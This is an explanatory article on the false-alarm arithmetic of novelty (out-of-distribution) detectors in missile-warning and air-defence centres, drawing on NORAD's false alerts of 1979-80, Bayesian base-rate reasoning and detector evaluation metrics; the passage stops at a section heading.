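# False alarms from novelty detectors in peacetime missile warning and air defence

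## What a novelty detector does in a warning centre

A novelty detector is software that measures how much an input to a machine classifier differs from the classifier's training data, and raises a flag when the difference exceeds a set limit. Machine-learning researchers also call it an out-of-distribution detector. A flag means that the classifier's answer deserves less trust than usual.

Missile-warning and air-defence centres have good reason to want a novelty detector, since their software may have to classify weapons that nobody has recorded before. They are also among the hardest places to use one, because years pass without an attack while test launches, fires, new space rockets and ageing sensors keep producing unusual data. Nearly all of the detector's peacetime flags would be mistaken or concern something harmless. A crew that has checked hundreds of them without finding a threat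 may start responding slowly or carelessly, which researchers call alarm fatigue.

### From the sensor to the senior officers

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) describes in full how warnings were handled in the 1980s at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Satellites usually supplied the first sign of a missile launch. Sensor data went automatically to NORAD's complex inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where the Command Director contacted the sensor sites to check whether the report was a valid threat. At the same time, the Pentagon's command centre opened a Missile Display Conference, a call linking it to the command posts of NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The Command Director then told everyone on the call whether the launch threatened North America.

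Minutes after the satellite report, radars picked up the missile and predicted where it would land. No significant action followed until a second kind of sensor had confirmed the first, unless a single source gave early and substantial evidence. Crews went through this often because foreign launches were routine. Air defence was organised similarly. Radar sites sent data to regional control centres, and pairs of fighters stood on alert to intercept incoming aircraft.

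Much of the equipment has changed, but people still judge what it detects. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the US Space Force retired the last two satellites of its oldest warning constellation in September 2026. In 2025, Space Operations Command described the present warning unit as having three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing systems as semi-automated, since they detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the data.

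Warning centres put classifier software between the sensors and the crew because false alarms far outnumber real events. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event.

### How a classifier can be sure and wrong

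A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers collect examples with known answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches those answers. The project that Sodders describes uses this method to label tracks real or false. A track is a series of detections that software has joined up as one moving object, and the algorithms use dozens of its features, including speed and altitude. A trial on more than 100,000 tracks indicated that the method could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real events. *Ground Systems*, a web page by the contractor Northrop Grumman, reports a 70% reduction and identifies the data as archived tracks, real and false, from the infrared warning satellites.

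Neither figure applies to a missile unlike anything in the archive, because the trial included no such missile. The classifier would often fail to report low confidence if one appeared, because of how classifiers calculate confidence.

A typical classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into shares with the softmax formula, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The shares always add up to 100%, with none left for "something else", so a classifier whose only classes are "missile" and "aircraft" will label a volcano as one or the other.

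A classifier's confidence can stay the same or even rise as inputs get further from the training data. Suppose a classifier has two classes, real and false, and a single feature $x$, the rate at which a heat source brightens. False tracks in the archive cluster around $x = 2$ and real ones around $x = 6$, and after training the score for "real" exceeds the score for "false" by $3(x - 4)$. At $x = 6$, the confidence in "real" is 99.8%. At $x = 12$, which is twice the rate of a typical missile on record and quite possibly a sensor fault, the confidence is within one part in ten billion of certainty. This happens because the confidence in "real" keeps rising as $x$ moves further above the classifier's boundary at $x = 4$.

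A novelty detector compares the input with the training data, regardless of which class the classifier chose, and produces a score $s(x)$ that rises as the input becomes less like that data. If $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$, the software flags the input. One of the simplest of the many formulas for $s$ is the input's distance from the centre of the nearest class, in units of that class's spread.

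### One infrared detection, step by step

Suppose that a satellite picks up a bright, moving spot over a coastal spaceport. The source is the first flight of a new space rocket, though nobody in the warning centre knows that yet. The processing software joins successive detections into a track and extracts three features: climb rate, burn time and peak brightness. (All the numbers that follow are invented.)

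The classifier has three classes: ballistic missile, space launch and non-rocket. This rocket climbs fast, as missiles do, and its raw scores for the three classes are 7, 3 and 1. Softmax converts these to 98% for ballistic missile, 1.8% for space launch and 0.2% for non-rocket. A crew with only the classifier's output would conclude that the rocket is a ballistic missile.

The novelty detector takes the same three features. The nearest class is ballistic missile, and the track lies 1 standard deviation from the centre of that class in climb rate, 0.5 in burn time and 6 in brightness. The brightness differs so much because a new fuel gives the rocket a much dimmer plume than anything in the archive. The score, which treats the features as independent, is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2 + 6^2} \approx 6.1$. The threshold is 4, so a flag appears beside the label. If the features of familiar tracks followed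 normal distributions, only about 1.1 familiar tracks in 1,000 would score above 4. Real sensor data seldom do, so a designer has to measure that rate.

The duty crew then checks for an announced space launch and calls the sensor site. The radars show an object on its way to orbit with no impact point on land, so the crew closes the matter. The detector worked correctly, and its flag had some value because it gave the crew a reason to doubt the 98%, but the object it flagged was not dangerous.

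What a novelty detector can catch depends on where engineers install it. In 1980, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a faulty 46-cent chip put false attack signals on the monitors at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, and other sources disproved them within a minute or two. A detector that scored sensor data before it reached a classifier would have found nothing unusual, because the fault was further along, in the equipment that relayed warnings.

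### Unfamiliar inputs and attacks

The detector's score indicates whether an input is unfamiliar, not whether it is part of an attack. Both attack and non-attack inputs can be familiar or unfamiliar.

| | Harmless | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A test of a long-serving missile from its usual range. The detector should stay silent. | The same type of missile, fired at a city. The detector should stay silent here too. |
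| **Unfamiliar** | The first flight of a new space rocket. The detector should flag it. | The first use of a weapon that no sensor has recorded. The detector should flag it. |

While its engines burn, a missile of a familiar type looks much the same on a test flight as on its way to a city, so a good novelty detector gives both flights a low score. Telling them apart depends on where the missiles are heading, how many there are and what is going on in the world. Agahi makes a related point about AI in general, that software may detect launches well and still lack the political and military context needed to recognise a genuine threat. A silent detector therefore indicates only that the classifier is receiving the kind of data its builders had, which is no reassurance about war.

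When the detector flags a real attack as unfamiliar, a crew used to false alarms may assume the flag is probably a glitch and reject a correct label. The flag removes one reason to trust the label, so the crew needs to check the other sensors again, but it is not evidence that the label is wrong.

Some harmless inputs are designed to look like an attack. In 1979 someone at NORAD loaded a test disk into the live system by mistake, causing a false attack warning that officials took three minutes to recognise and correct. Engineers have few real mass attacks on which to train a classifier. Albon notes that the now-retired satellites detected Iraqi launches in the 1991 Gulf War, but those were theatre missiles, very different from a nuclear strike on North America. Much of the training data would probably have to come from tests and simulations, and a novelty detector built on the same data would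 not flag a simulated attack as unusual.

### The terms for errors and rates

Two kinds of unwanted flag need separate names because they have different causes. A false novelty flag is a detector error that marks a familiar kind of input as new, such as an ordinary missile test whose features fell at the edge of the usual range. A nuisance flag marks an input that is unfamiliar but harmless and calls for no action, such as the new space rocket. The same source can produce both kinds at different times. Albon records that the old satellites' infrared sensors also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions. The first eruption after a detector goes into service might produce a nuisance flag, but once engineers have added many eruptions to the training data, a flag on a similar eruption would be a false novelty flag.

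The false-positive rate, written α, is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it flags. Suppliers tend to quote both rates, but good values for both don't guarantee less work for the crew. A low α limits false novelty flags but not nuisance flags. A higher detection rate produces more nuisance flags, because nearly everything unfamiliar in peacetime is harmless, so a better detector could leave the crew busier than before.

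The base rate is how common the thing sought is, either as a share of all inputs or as a number per year. It depends on whether one is looking for unfamiliar inputs or for attacks. Unfamiliar inputs may turn up every week, while the base rate of missile attacks on North America has so far been zero. The "real" events in the Space Force's count are real missile events, which include peaceful test launches.

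Predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. A novelty detector's flag is correct if the input is in fact unfamiliar, and by that measure the predictive value might be fairly high. But if a commander takes the flags as warnings of attack, the share that are correct is zero in every year without an attack, however good the detector is. A requirement for "a predictive value of at least 50%" is therefore close to meaningless without a definition of what the flags are supposed to predict. Predictive value also depends on the base rate, so a figure from a laboratory test where perhaps half of the inputs are unfamiliar will not apply to a centre where very few are.

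### What is publicly known about AI in nuclear warning in late 2026

As of December 2026, no known public source describes a novelty detector in service in a nuclear warning centre. Because these systems are secret, this is only weak evidence that none exists. Governments and contractors have disclosed information only about other kinds of AI, and their accounts do not fully agree.

In September 2025 the Space Force accepted new software, part of a programme called FORGE, to process data from its warning satellites. The contractor, SciTec (2025), advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says the processing lets the system detect stealthier threats sooner. Neither Space Operations Command nor Space Systems Command, which bought the software, mentioned AI in its own published account of the delivery. If SciTec is right about the gain in sensitivity, a novelty detector attached to such a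 system would flag more events, because the system would pick up faint sources that older archives do not contain.

The false-track classifier was due to enter service by early 2025, but it is unclear from the public record whether it did. It would be an ordinary classifier, with the weakness on unfamiliar inputs that a novelty detector is meant to cover.

Broader surveys are vaguer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 60 specialists. They took it as given that AI is already present in parts of nuclear command, control and communications, and listed eight kinds of use, with early warning of launches under "situation monitoring". They thought that using AI to combine data from early-warning sites might raise the risk of accidental error. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons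 Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) also says that AI is beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise, and that governments understand little of the risks. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, behind uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists radars and early-warning platforms among the systems into which China has brought AI.

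Agahi raises the possibility that AI could check sensor readings for unusual patterns, so that operators can tell when a faulty sensor has caused a warning. This is the closest thing to a novelty detector in this literature. It would catch some unfamiliar inputs, but it is meant to find faulty equipment and might miss a new weapon detected by a working sensor.

*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports on a call for software that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data within five seconds, and preferably two. In the call, the Pentagon acknowledges that existing tools struggle to track emerging threats and to keep threat models current. It asks for "confidence-scored alerts", which may or may not help, depending on how the confidence is calculated. A softmax share would be the wrong measure, because the new rocket over the spaceport scored 98%.

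## Counting the inputs and calculating the expected flags

The expected number of false novelty flags in a year is the number of familiar inputs the detector scores that year multiplied by its false-positive rate α. The number of inputs is hard to determine because it depends on what the designers treat as one input. For a single satellite, it could be a few thousand a year or many trillions.

### Pixels, frames, tracks and events

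The unit of judgement is the thing that receives one score. It might be a pixel, a frame (one complete image), a track or an event. An event is something that happens in the world, such as a launch, and it can produce several tracks if several satellites see it. Designers of a detector for warning satellites would have a choice of unit. According to a Department of Defense fact sheet, the sensors of the Space-Based Infrared System, one of the US warning constellations, send the ground both unprocessed data and events that they have already picked out on board.

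In an invented example, a camera with a million pixels takes one frame a second, and a year of its frames yields 80,000 tracks and 3,000 events. The camera produces about 31.5 million frames and 31.5 trillion pixel readings a year. At an α of 0.1%, the detector would raise about 3 false flags a year if it scored events, 80 if it scored tracks, 31,500 if it scored frames and 31.5 billion if it scored pixels. A buyer therefore can't work out how many false flags to expect from a promised "false-positive rate of 0.1%" unless the supplier names the unit.

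Converting a rate from one unit to another takes some care. A track can last for minutes, and software may score it again with each new detection. If the detector scores a familiar track $m$ times, and the crew sees a flag whenever any one of those scores exceeds the threshold, the false-positive rate for the whole track is

$$\alpha_{\text{track}} = 1 - (1-\alpha)^m$$

provided that the errors are independent. With 30 scores per track, 0.1% becomes 3.0%. In practice successive views of one object look much alike, so a track that escapes a flag at first will probably go on escaping it, and the true rate lies somewhere between 0.1% and 3.0%. The designer can find out where only by testing on whole tracks.

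### NORAD's count of display conferences

The most useful public count of a warning centre's inputs comes from two senators' investigation of two false alerts in June 1980, carried out for the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the number of Missile Display Conferences, the calls in which command posts evaluate a possible detection. In the 18 months from January 1979 to the end of June 1980, the command posts held 3,850 of these calls, of which 3,703 were routine and 147 concerned possible threats to North America.

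If a threat still seemed possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference. This brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and began the first measures to protect the forces. There were four in those 18 months:

- **3 October 1979.** A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, there to detect missiles from submarines, picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and reported a launch and an impact. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon woke William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, to tell him about it.
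- **9 November 1979.** Simulated data entered NORAD's live computer system. The usual story is that someone loaded the wrong tape or disk, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes it. In that account, software that was testing the computers with a simulated attack somehow reached the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated.
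- **15 March 1980.** Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as training, and one of them produced an unusual "threat fan", the area where a missile might land. The fan took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a memo to the White House. The conference ended after five minutes, once the predicted impact had moved to Kamchatka, on the Soviet side of the Pacific.
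- **3 June 1980.** A bad chip in a communications computer produced false reports of missiles.

The final step would have been a missile attack conference with the President. None had ever taken place.

A novelty detector at the sensors might have flagged two of the four incidents, the falling rocket body and the missile with the odd fan. Both were harmless, so these would have been nuisance flags. The detector probably would not have flagged the other two. The simulated attack in November resembled the attacks that engineers expect, and the June fault was outside the sensors.

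The count for these 18 months is not a reliable estimate for other years. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives seven years of figures supplied by NORAD.

| Year | Routine display conferences | On possible threats | Total | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 1,610 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 1,079 | 2 |
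| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 1,622 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 3,964 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 3,037 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 3,934 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 3,549 | 0 |

The total rose by a factor of 2.4 between 1979 and 1980. Marsh gives three reasons for the general increase: NORAD had more sensitive sensors, which operators had to keep calibrating and testing; the Soviet Union was testing more missiles; and, in a procedural change, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had revised the criteria for calling a conference. A detector with a constant α of 1% that scored one input per conference would have raised about 16 false flags in 1979 and 40 in 1980. An engineer who looked only at the flags might have concluded that the detector was deteriorating.

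The same record can give very different input counts depending on the unit chosen. In the appendix to their study of inadvertent nuclear war, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) put the number of display conferences at 43 to 255 a year for 1977–1983, the lowest and highest figures in the "possible threats" column. These figures suit a model of how a false alarm could lead to war, but a designer who took them for the number of inputs would underestimate the detector's workload by a factor of between 14 and 37, depending on the year.

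### What the count leaves out

The total also combines conferences with different causes. Hart and Goldwater include those that NORAD called because someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor, which might make it produce unusual data. A declassified memo at the National Security Archive describes two more that began with tests: one in which a radar's computer processed a simulated target as real, and one in which an operator's error caused a station in Australia to transmit test data as real data. A detector would have to score all such inputs, and its designers would have to decide whether data from a reconfigured sensor counts as familiar.

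Computer and communications faults are mostly missing from the total. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that equipment might transmit false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980. According to a review of the same figures on the research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), the report implies that such faults would not have triggered a display conference.

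The most serious omission comes from screening. According to Hart and Goldwater, the warning process started when a satellite's infrared reading resembled previously observed signatures of Soviet missiles. They describe the balance between missing a launch and burdening the system with irrelevant data as a continuing problem. Anything that looked too little like a known missile therefore never reached a conference, and a novelty detector would be most likely to flag those inputs. Scoring only what reached the conferences would be easier, but the detector might miss a new weapon that the screening had already discarded. A detector placed before the screening might catch the weapon, but it would have to score far more inputs.

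It is hard to establish how many more there are for today's sensors. When the Space-Based Infrared System was coming into service, an official, Mellor, said that US infrared sensors tracked over 300 missile events and over 10,000 "events of interest" in a typical year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The more recent Space Force count that Sodders reported is about 78,000 potential missile events a year. The two counts are hard to reconcile, since Mellor's figures imply about 33 events of interest for each missile event, while Sodders's figure is 1,200 false alarms for each real one. The likeliest explanation is that they count different things at different stages of processing. Either count gives a designer a better starting point than the conferences, but neither can replace a count taken at the exact point where the detector will sit.

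### From a rate to a number of flags

Suppose that the detector scores $N$ familiar inputs in a period and flags each with probability α. Each input contributes α flags on average, so the expected number of false flags is

$$E = N\alpha$$

This holds even if the errors depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. Strictly, $N$ should exclude the unfamiliar inputs, but in peacetime they are so few that using the total makes little difference.

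The chance of at least one false flag does depend on independence. If the errors are independent, the chance that all $N$ inputs escape is $(1-\alpha)^N$. For small α this is very close to $e^{-N\alpha}$, and so

$$P(\text{at least one}) \approx 1 - e^{-N\alpha}$$

The table applies $N\alpha$ to the NORAD conferences, the two later counts and a detector that makes one judgement every second for a year.

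| Inputs | Number | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.1% | α = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 | 3,850 in 18 months | 193 | 39 | 4 | 0.004 |
| Events of interest (Mellor's figure) | 10,000 a year | 500 | 100 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Potential missile events (Space Force figure) | 78,000 a year | 3,900 | 780 | 78 | 0.08 |
| One judgement per second | 31.5 million a year | 1.6 million | 315,000 | 31,500 | 32 |

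An α of 5% would be troublesome even for the heavily screened conferences, producing a false flag about every three days. An α of 0.1% would produce only four in 18 months, few enough for any crew to investigate. But software that works on raw images could easily make one judgement per second, and at that pace even an α of one in a million would produce a false flag roughly every 11 days.

The second formula shows how small α must be to make a year without false flags likely. There were about 2,567 conferences a year, so at an α of 0.1% the chance of at least one false flag in a year is 92%. For a 95% chance of no false flags in a year, $N\alpha$ must be no more than about 0.05, which means an α of about 1 in 50,000. A detector that makes one judgement per second would need an α of about 1 in 600 million for the same chance.

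α is fixed in all of these calculations, but it may drift as sensors age and the world changes. The expected number of flags would then change in proportion.

### What share of the flags are correct

A commander who sees a flag will want to know how likely it is that the input really is unfamiliar. That is the predictive value, and Bayes' rule gives it. Let $\pi$ be the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar and $d$ the detection rate. A fraction $\pi d$ of all inputs are unfamiliar and raise a flag, and a fraction $(1-\pi)\alpha$ are familiar and raise one anyway. The predictive value is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

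$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

A year might have 2,569 inputs, of which 2,567 are familiar (the average rate of the NORAD conferences) and two are truly unfamiliar. A detector that flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs (its detection rate) and 1% of familiar ones (its α) would raise an average of 1.8 correct flags and 25.7 false ones. About 6.6% of its flags, or one in 15, would be correct.

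The figure of two unfamiliar inputs a year is a guess. It is similar to the two incidents in 18 months that a detector might have flagged among the threat assessment conferences, but unfamiliar inputs that alarmed nobody would add to the number. With 20 a year, the predictive value would be 41%, which looks much better, but nearly all the extra flags would concern harmless things.

Lowering α raises the predictive value far more than raising the detection rate does. If the detector caught both unfamiliar inputs every time, the predictive value would rise only from 6.6% to 7.2%. Cutting α to 0.1% while keeping the detection rate at 90% would raise it to 41%. The same detector may not be able to do this, since raising its threshold to lower α also lowers the detection rate.

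Computer security ran into this problem decades ago. Intrusion detectors monitor computer activity logs for signs of a break-in, and one type, the anomaly detector, flags whatever is unusual. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users and a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million, or 0.002%, belong to an intrusion.

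Axelsson calculated that even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be correct. If it caught 70% of intrusions at that rate, 58% of its alarms would be correct. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 units a day, which at this rate would produce 100 false alarms and at most two real ones.

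Axelsson concluded that one should compare the false alarm rate with the number of intrusions one expects to find, not with the number of false alarms that could in theory occur. The operator sees only the flagged records, not the 99.9% of harmless ones that make an error rate of 0.1% sound low. When Axelsson compared published test results with his target, every anomaly detector had a false alarm rate at least ten times too high, while a few of the other systems came close. Those systems date from the 1990s, so their results are weak evidence of what software can do now. The arithmetic still holds, although Axelsson admitted that his base rates were subjective.

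His imaginary site had two real intrusions every day, so its security officer, unlike the staff of a warning centre, would get regular practice at handling genuine alarms.

An unflagged input is easier to interpret than a flagged one, but a crew learns less from it than it might seem. In the example, the detector misses 0.2 unfamiliar inputs a year and correctly ignores about 2,541 familiar ones, so about 1 in 12,700 unflagged inputs is unfamiliar. Before the detector scores an input, the chance that it is unfamiliar is already only about 1 in 1,300, so most of the reassurance comes from the rarity of unfamiliar inputs.

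### What share of the flags mark an attack

Estimating how often a flag would mark an attack requires assuming a chance of attack. Suppose that chance is 1% a year, that an attack would arrive as a single input, and that the detector would flag it 90% of the time. The expected number of flags on attacks is then 0.009 a year, or about one a century, against about 27.5 other flags a year, so about 1 flag in 3,000 would mark an attack.

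A flag raises the chance that a given input is the attack more than 80-fold, but from a starting point of only about 1 in 257,000. The 90% figure also depends on the attacker using a new weapon, because a flag on a familiar type of missile would not be evidence of an attack.

Even if α were zero and the detector raised no false flags, it would still raise 1.8 nuisance flags a year on unfamiliar but harmless objects, and only about 1 flag in 200 would mark an attack.

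The chance of attack also varies. Suppose relations collapse and the chance of an attack in the coming week rises to 1%. The detector raises about half a flag in an ordinary week, so about 1 flag in 60 would now mark an attack, with the same software. Warning centres have made a similar allowance informally. Barrett and colleagues liken strategic intelligence about an adversary's intentions to a Bayesian prior, the probability assigned before seeing new data. They quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Blair thought this was dangerous because, in a crisis, intelligence would supply one of the two signs and a single false alarm could supply the other. The higher prior is correct in such a week, but it makes a false flag more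 dangerous.

### Sixty-five years without an attack

The figure of 1% a year needs justifying, since no missile attack on North America has ever occurred. The probability could still be above zero, and statisticians use a simple rule to work out how high it could be.

If the chance of an attack is $p$ each year and the years are independent, the chance of $n$ quiet years in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the more surprising the quiet becomes. The usual convention is to rule out any $p$ that would make the quiet run less than 5% likely, so the upper limit is the solution of

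$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This result, known as the rule of three, means that if an event has not occurred in $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about $3/n$.

US early-warning radars date from about 1960, when one in Greenland mistook echoes from the moon for a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive. There has been no real attack in the roughly 65 years since, which puts the upper bound on the yearly chance of one at $3/65$, or about 4.6%. The record is therefore compatible with a yearly chance of 4%, 1% or practically zero. Counting days instead of years does not lower the bound, because 65 years is about 23,700 days, and the resulting bound of 0.013% a day is again about 4.6% a year.

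About 1 flag in 660 would mark an attack at the upper bound, and about 1 in 30,000 at a yearly chance of 0.1%. The ratio depends heavily on the assumed chance, but across this range the crew would almost never see a flag that marked an attack.

But the years are not really alike, which weakens the rule. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that only a handful of crises since 1945 have made nuclear use even remotely plausible, and that forecasters therefore lack the data they would normally use to calibrate themselves. If nearly all the risk falls in a few weeks of crisis, 65 years contain only a handful of relevant trials, and the bound for the next crisis is very loose. The record also has a selection problem, because a large nuclear attack might leave few analysts to record it.

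Bayesian methods give an estimate as well as a limit, but they require a starting assumption. Barrett and colleagues begin with every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely and update on the event-free trials. After $n$ such trials, the average of the resulting distribution is $1/(n+2)$, which is 1.5% for 65 years without an event. They used this method to estimate the chance that leaders would launch in response to a mistaken but apparently serious attack warning in calm times. They had one relevant case, a Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. Russia did not launch in response, so the average is one in three. With only one case, that figure mostly reflects the starting assumption and should not be taken as a measurement of how Russian or American leaders behave.

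Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds*, also used Bayes' theorem and estimated a much higher past risk. He considered three routes to nuclear war over 66 years (a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war) and put the expected probability that such a war would have happened at more than 50%. If the risk had been the same every year, that would be at least about 1% a year. This is well within the rule-of-three bound, so the lack of an attack so far doesn't rule it out. The 1% in the worked example is therefore defensible, though it may be high for an attack on North America in calm peacetime.

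### Several detectors at once

A warning centre with several kinds of sensor might give each its own novelty detector. If five detectors each score all 2,567 familiar inputs at an α of 1%, together they raise about 128 false flags a year, whether or not their errors are related.

The relation between the errors decides how many inputs receive a flag. If the detectors err independently, an input escapes only if all five stay silent, and the share of familiar inputs with at least one flag is

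$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

or about 126 inputs a year. If all five make their mistakes on the same inputs, the share remains 1%, and the crew has 26 inputs to investigate, each with five flags on it. The second case means less work, but it is risky in another way, because a crew may take five flags on one object for five independent pieces of evidence.

The same calculation applies when a single sensor feeds several detectors for different kinds of oddity, such as unusual brightness or motion. Even if each detector meets its specification, together they may produce several times as many flags as the centre planned for. A specification should therefore limit the total number of flags from the whole installation.

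### Flags that come in clusters

A crew could easily cope with an average of 26 false flags a year if they came one every fortnight, but they are unlikely to arrive so evenly because they often share a cause. A change to one sensor's settings may make every object it detects look strange until someone corrects the software.

Suppose each cause produces 13 flags, and causes arise independently twice a year on average. The yearly mean is still 26, but the chance of a year with no false flags rises from practically zero to $e^{-2}$, or 14%. The yearly total typically differs from 26 by about 18, compared with about 5 for single, independent flags. The difference is greatest for days with many flags. If flags were independent, five or more would fall on the same day about once in 200,000 years. If each cluster arrived within a day, this would happen about twice a year. In general, for clusters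 of $m$ flags, the chance of at least one false flag falls to about $1 - e^{-N\alpha/m}$, so quiet periods also become more common.

NORAD's own false alarms came in clusters. The National Security Archive lists false alerts on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980, and holds a Pentagon review from that June that attributes the false indications to one bad chip. According to Hart and Goldwater, the 6 June alert came while NORAD was trying to reproduce the 3 June error by running the system in the same configuration.

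Analysts have nonetheless tended to treat false alarms as independent because the mathematics is simpler. Marsh assumed one false alarm a year and calculated how likely a second was to follow within 27 minutes. She took this as the condition for two sensor systems to be in error together long enough to trigger a launch of US missiles. Since 27 minutes is about 0.005% of a year, she put the average wait for such a coincidence at more than 19,000 years. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett and colleagues also model false alarms as a Poisson process, the standard description of independent events at a steady rate.

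Marsh calculated her rate from the six threat assessment conferences held from 1978 to 1983. All six took place in the first three of those six years. If they had been independent events at a steady rate, the chance of that would have been 1 in 64. Marsh also notes that NORAD had changed its procedures by the time she wrote, so a false indication that the sensor site could not confirm would probably no longer lead to such a conference. The rate was not steady, so a wait of 19,000 years that assumes it was deserves little trust.

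The number of inputs is just as uneven. NORAD's display conferences averaged 2,685 a year between 1977 and 1983. Independent events at that rate would give yearly totals that typically differed from the average by about 52, but the actual totals differed by about 1,200. Inputs also come in bursts within a year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*, US warning satellites reported the Iranian missile strikes of April and October 2024, the largest missile attacks in history. If an attacker fired 100 missiles of a type missing from the training data in one night, a detector with a 90% detection rate would raise about 90 flags, more than three times its ordinary yearly total. All of these flags would be correct, but they would arrive when the crew had the least time to examine them.

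Bursts also distort the predictive value for attacks. The figure of 1 in 3,000 assumed that an attack would arrive as one input. If it arrived as 200 new missiles, and the yearly chance of an attack remained 1%, the expected number of flags on attacks would rise from 0.009 to 1.8 a year, and about 1 flag in 16 would mark an attack. The ratio improves only because one attack would be counted 180 times, and in 99 years out of 100 no flag would mark an attack. If all the flags on one attack count as a single episode, the ratio returns to about 1 in 2,700, which is a better guide for a crew judging a single flag on an ordinary night. A sudden burst of flags should be judged differently because bursts are rare, but a recalibrated sensor or a large foreign exercise could also produce one.

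## Checking that the false-positive rate will hold in service

The reliability of a detector's α depends on the test used to measure it. A test may be too small to establish a rate as low as 1 in 10,000, and a rate that was accurate when measured can rise later. Many research papers don't report α at a fixed threshold, so a buyer can't count on finding it in the literature.

### What AUROC and FPR95 measure

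Researchers quote AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, more than any other measure. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. According to *STOOD-X methodology* (2025), AUROC is the standard measure on OpenOOD, a public leaderboard for these detectors.

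AUROC covers every threshold, and nearly all of them would allow far too many false alarms for a warning centre. Suppose that familiar and unfamiliar scores follow normal distributions of equal width and the AUROC is 0.99. The detector would catch 33% of unfamiliar inputs with the threshold set for an α of 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that 1% of familiar inputs, perhaps all from one faulty radar, outscore every unfamiliar input, while the other 99% score below all of them. The AUROC is still 0.99, but the detector would catch no unfamiliar inputs at the same α.

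The other common score is FPR95, the false-positive rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar test inputs. A detector that flagged inputs at random would score about 95%, because it would flag familiar and unfamiliar inputs equally often. FPR95 looks more like α, but its threshold depends on which unfamiliar inputs are in the test. A warning centre has no sample of unrecorded weapons, so it could not find that threshold. FPR95 can also rank detectors in the wrong order. It is 5% for the first detector above and 1% for the second, even though the second catches nothing at a strict threshold.

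The definition of FPR95 also varies. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, sets the threshold so that the detector correctly accepts 95% of *familiar* data. This fixes α at 5%, and FPR95 is then the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses. A buyer comparing two FPR95 values should check that both use the same definition.

### Published results on radar images

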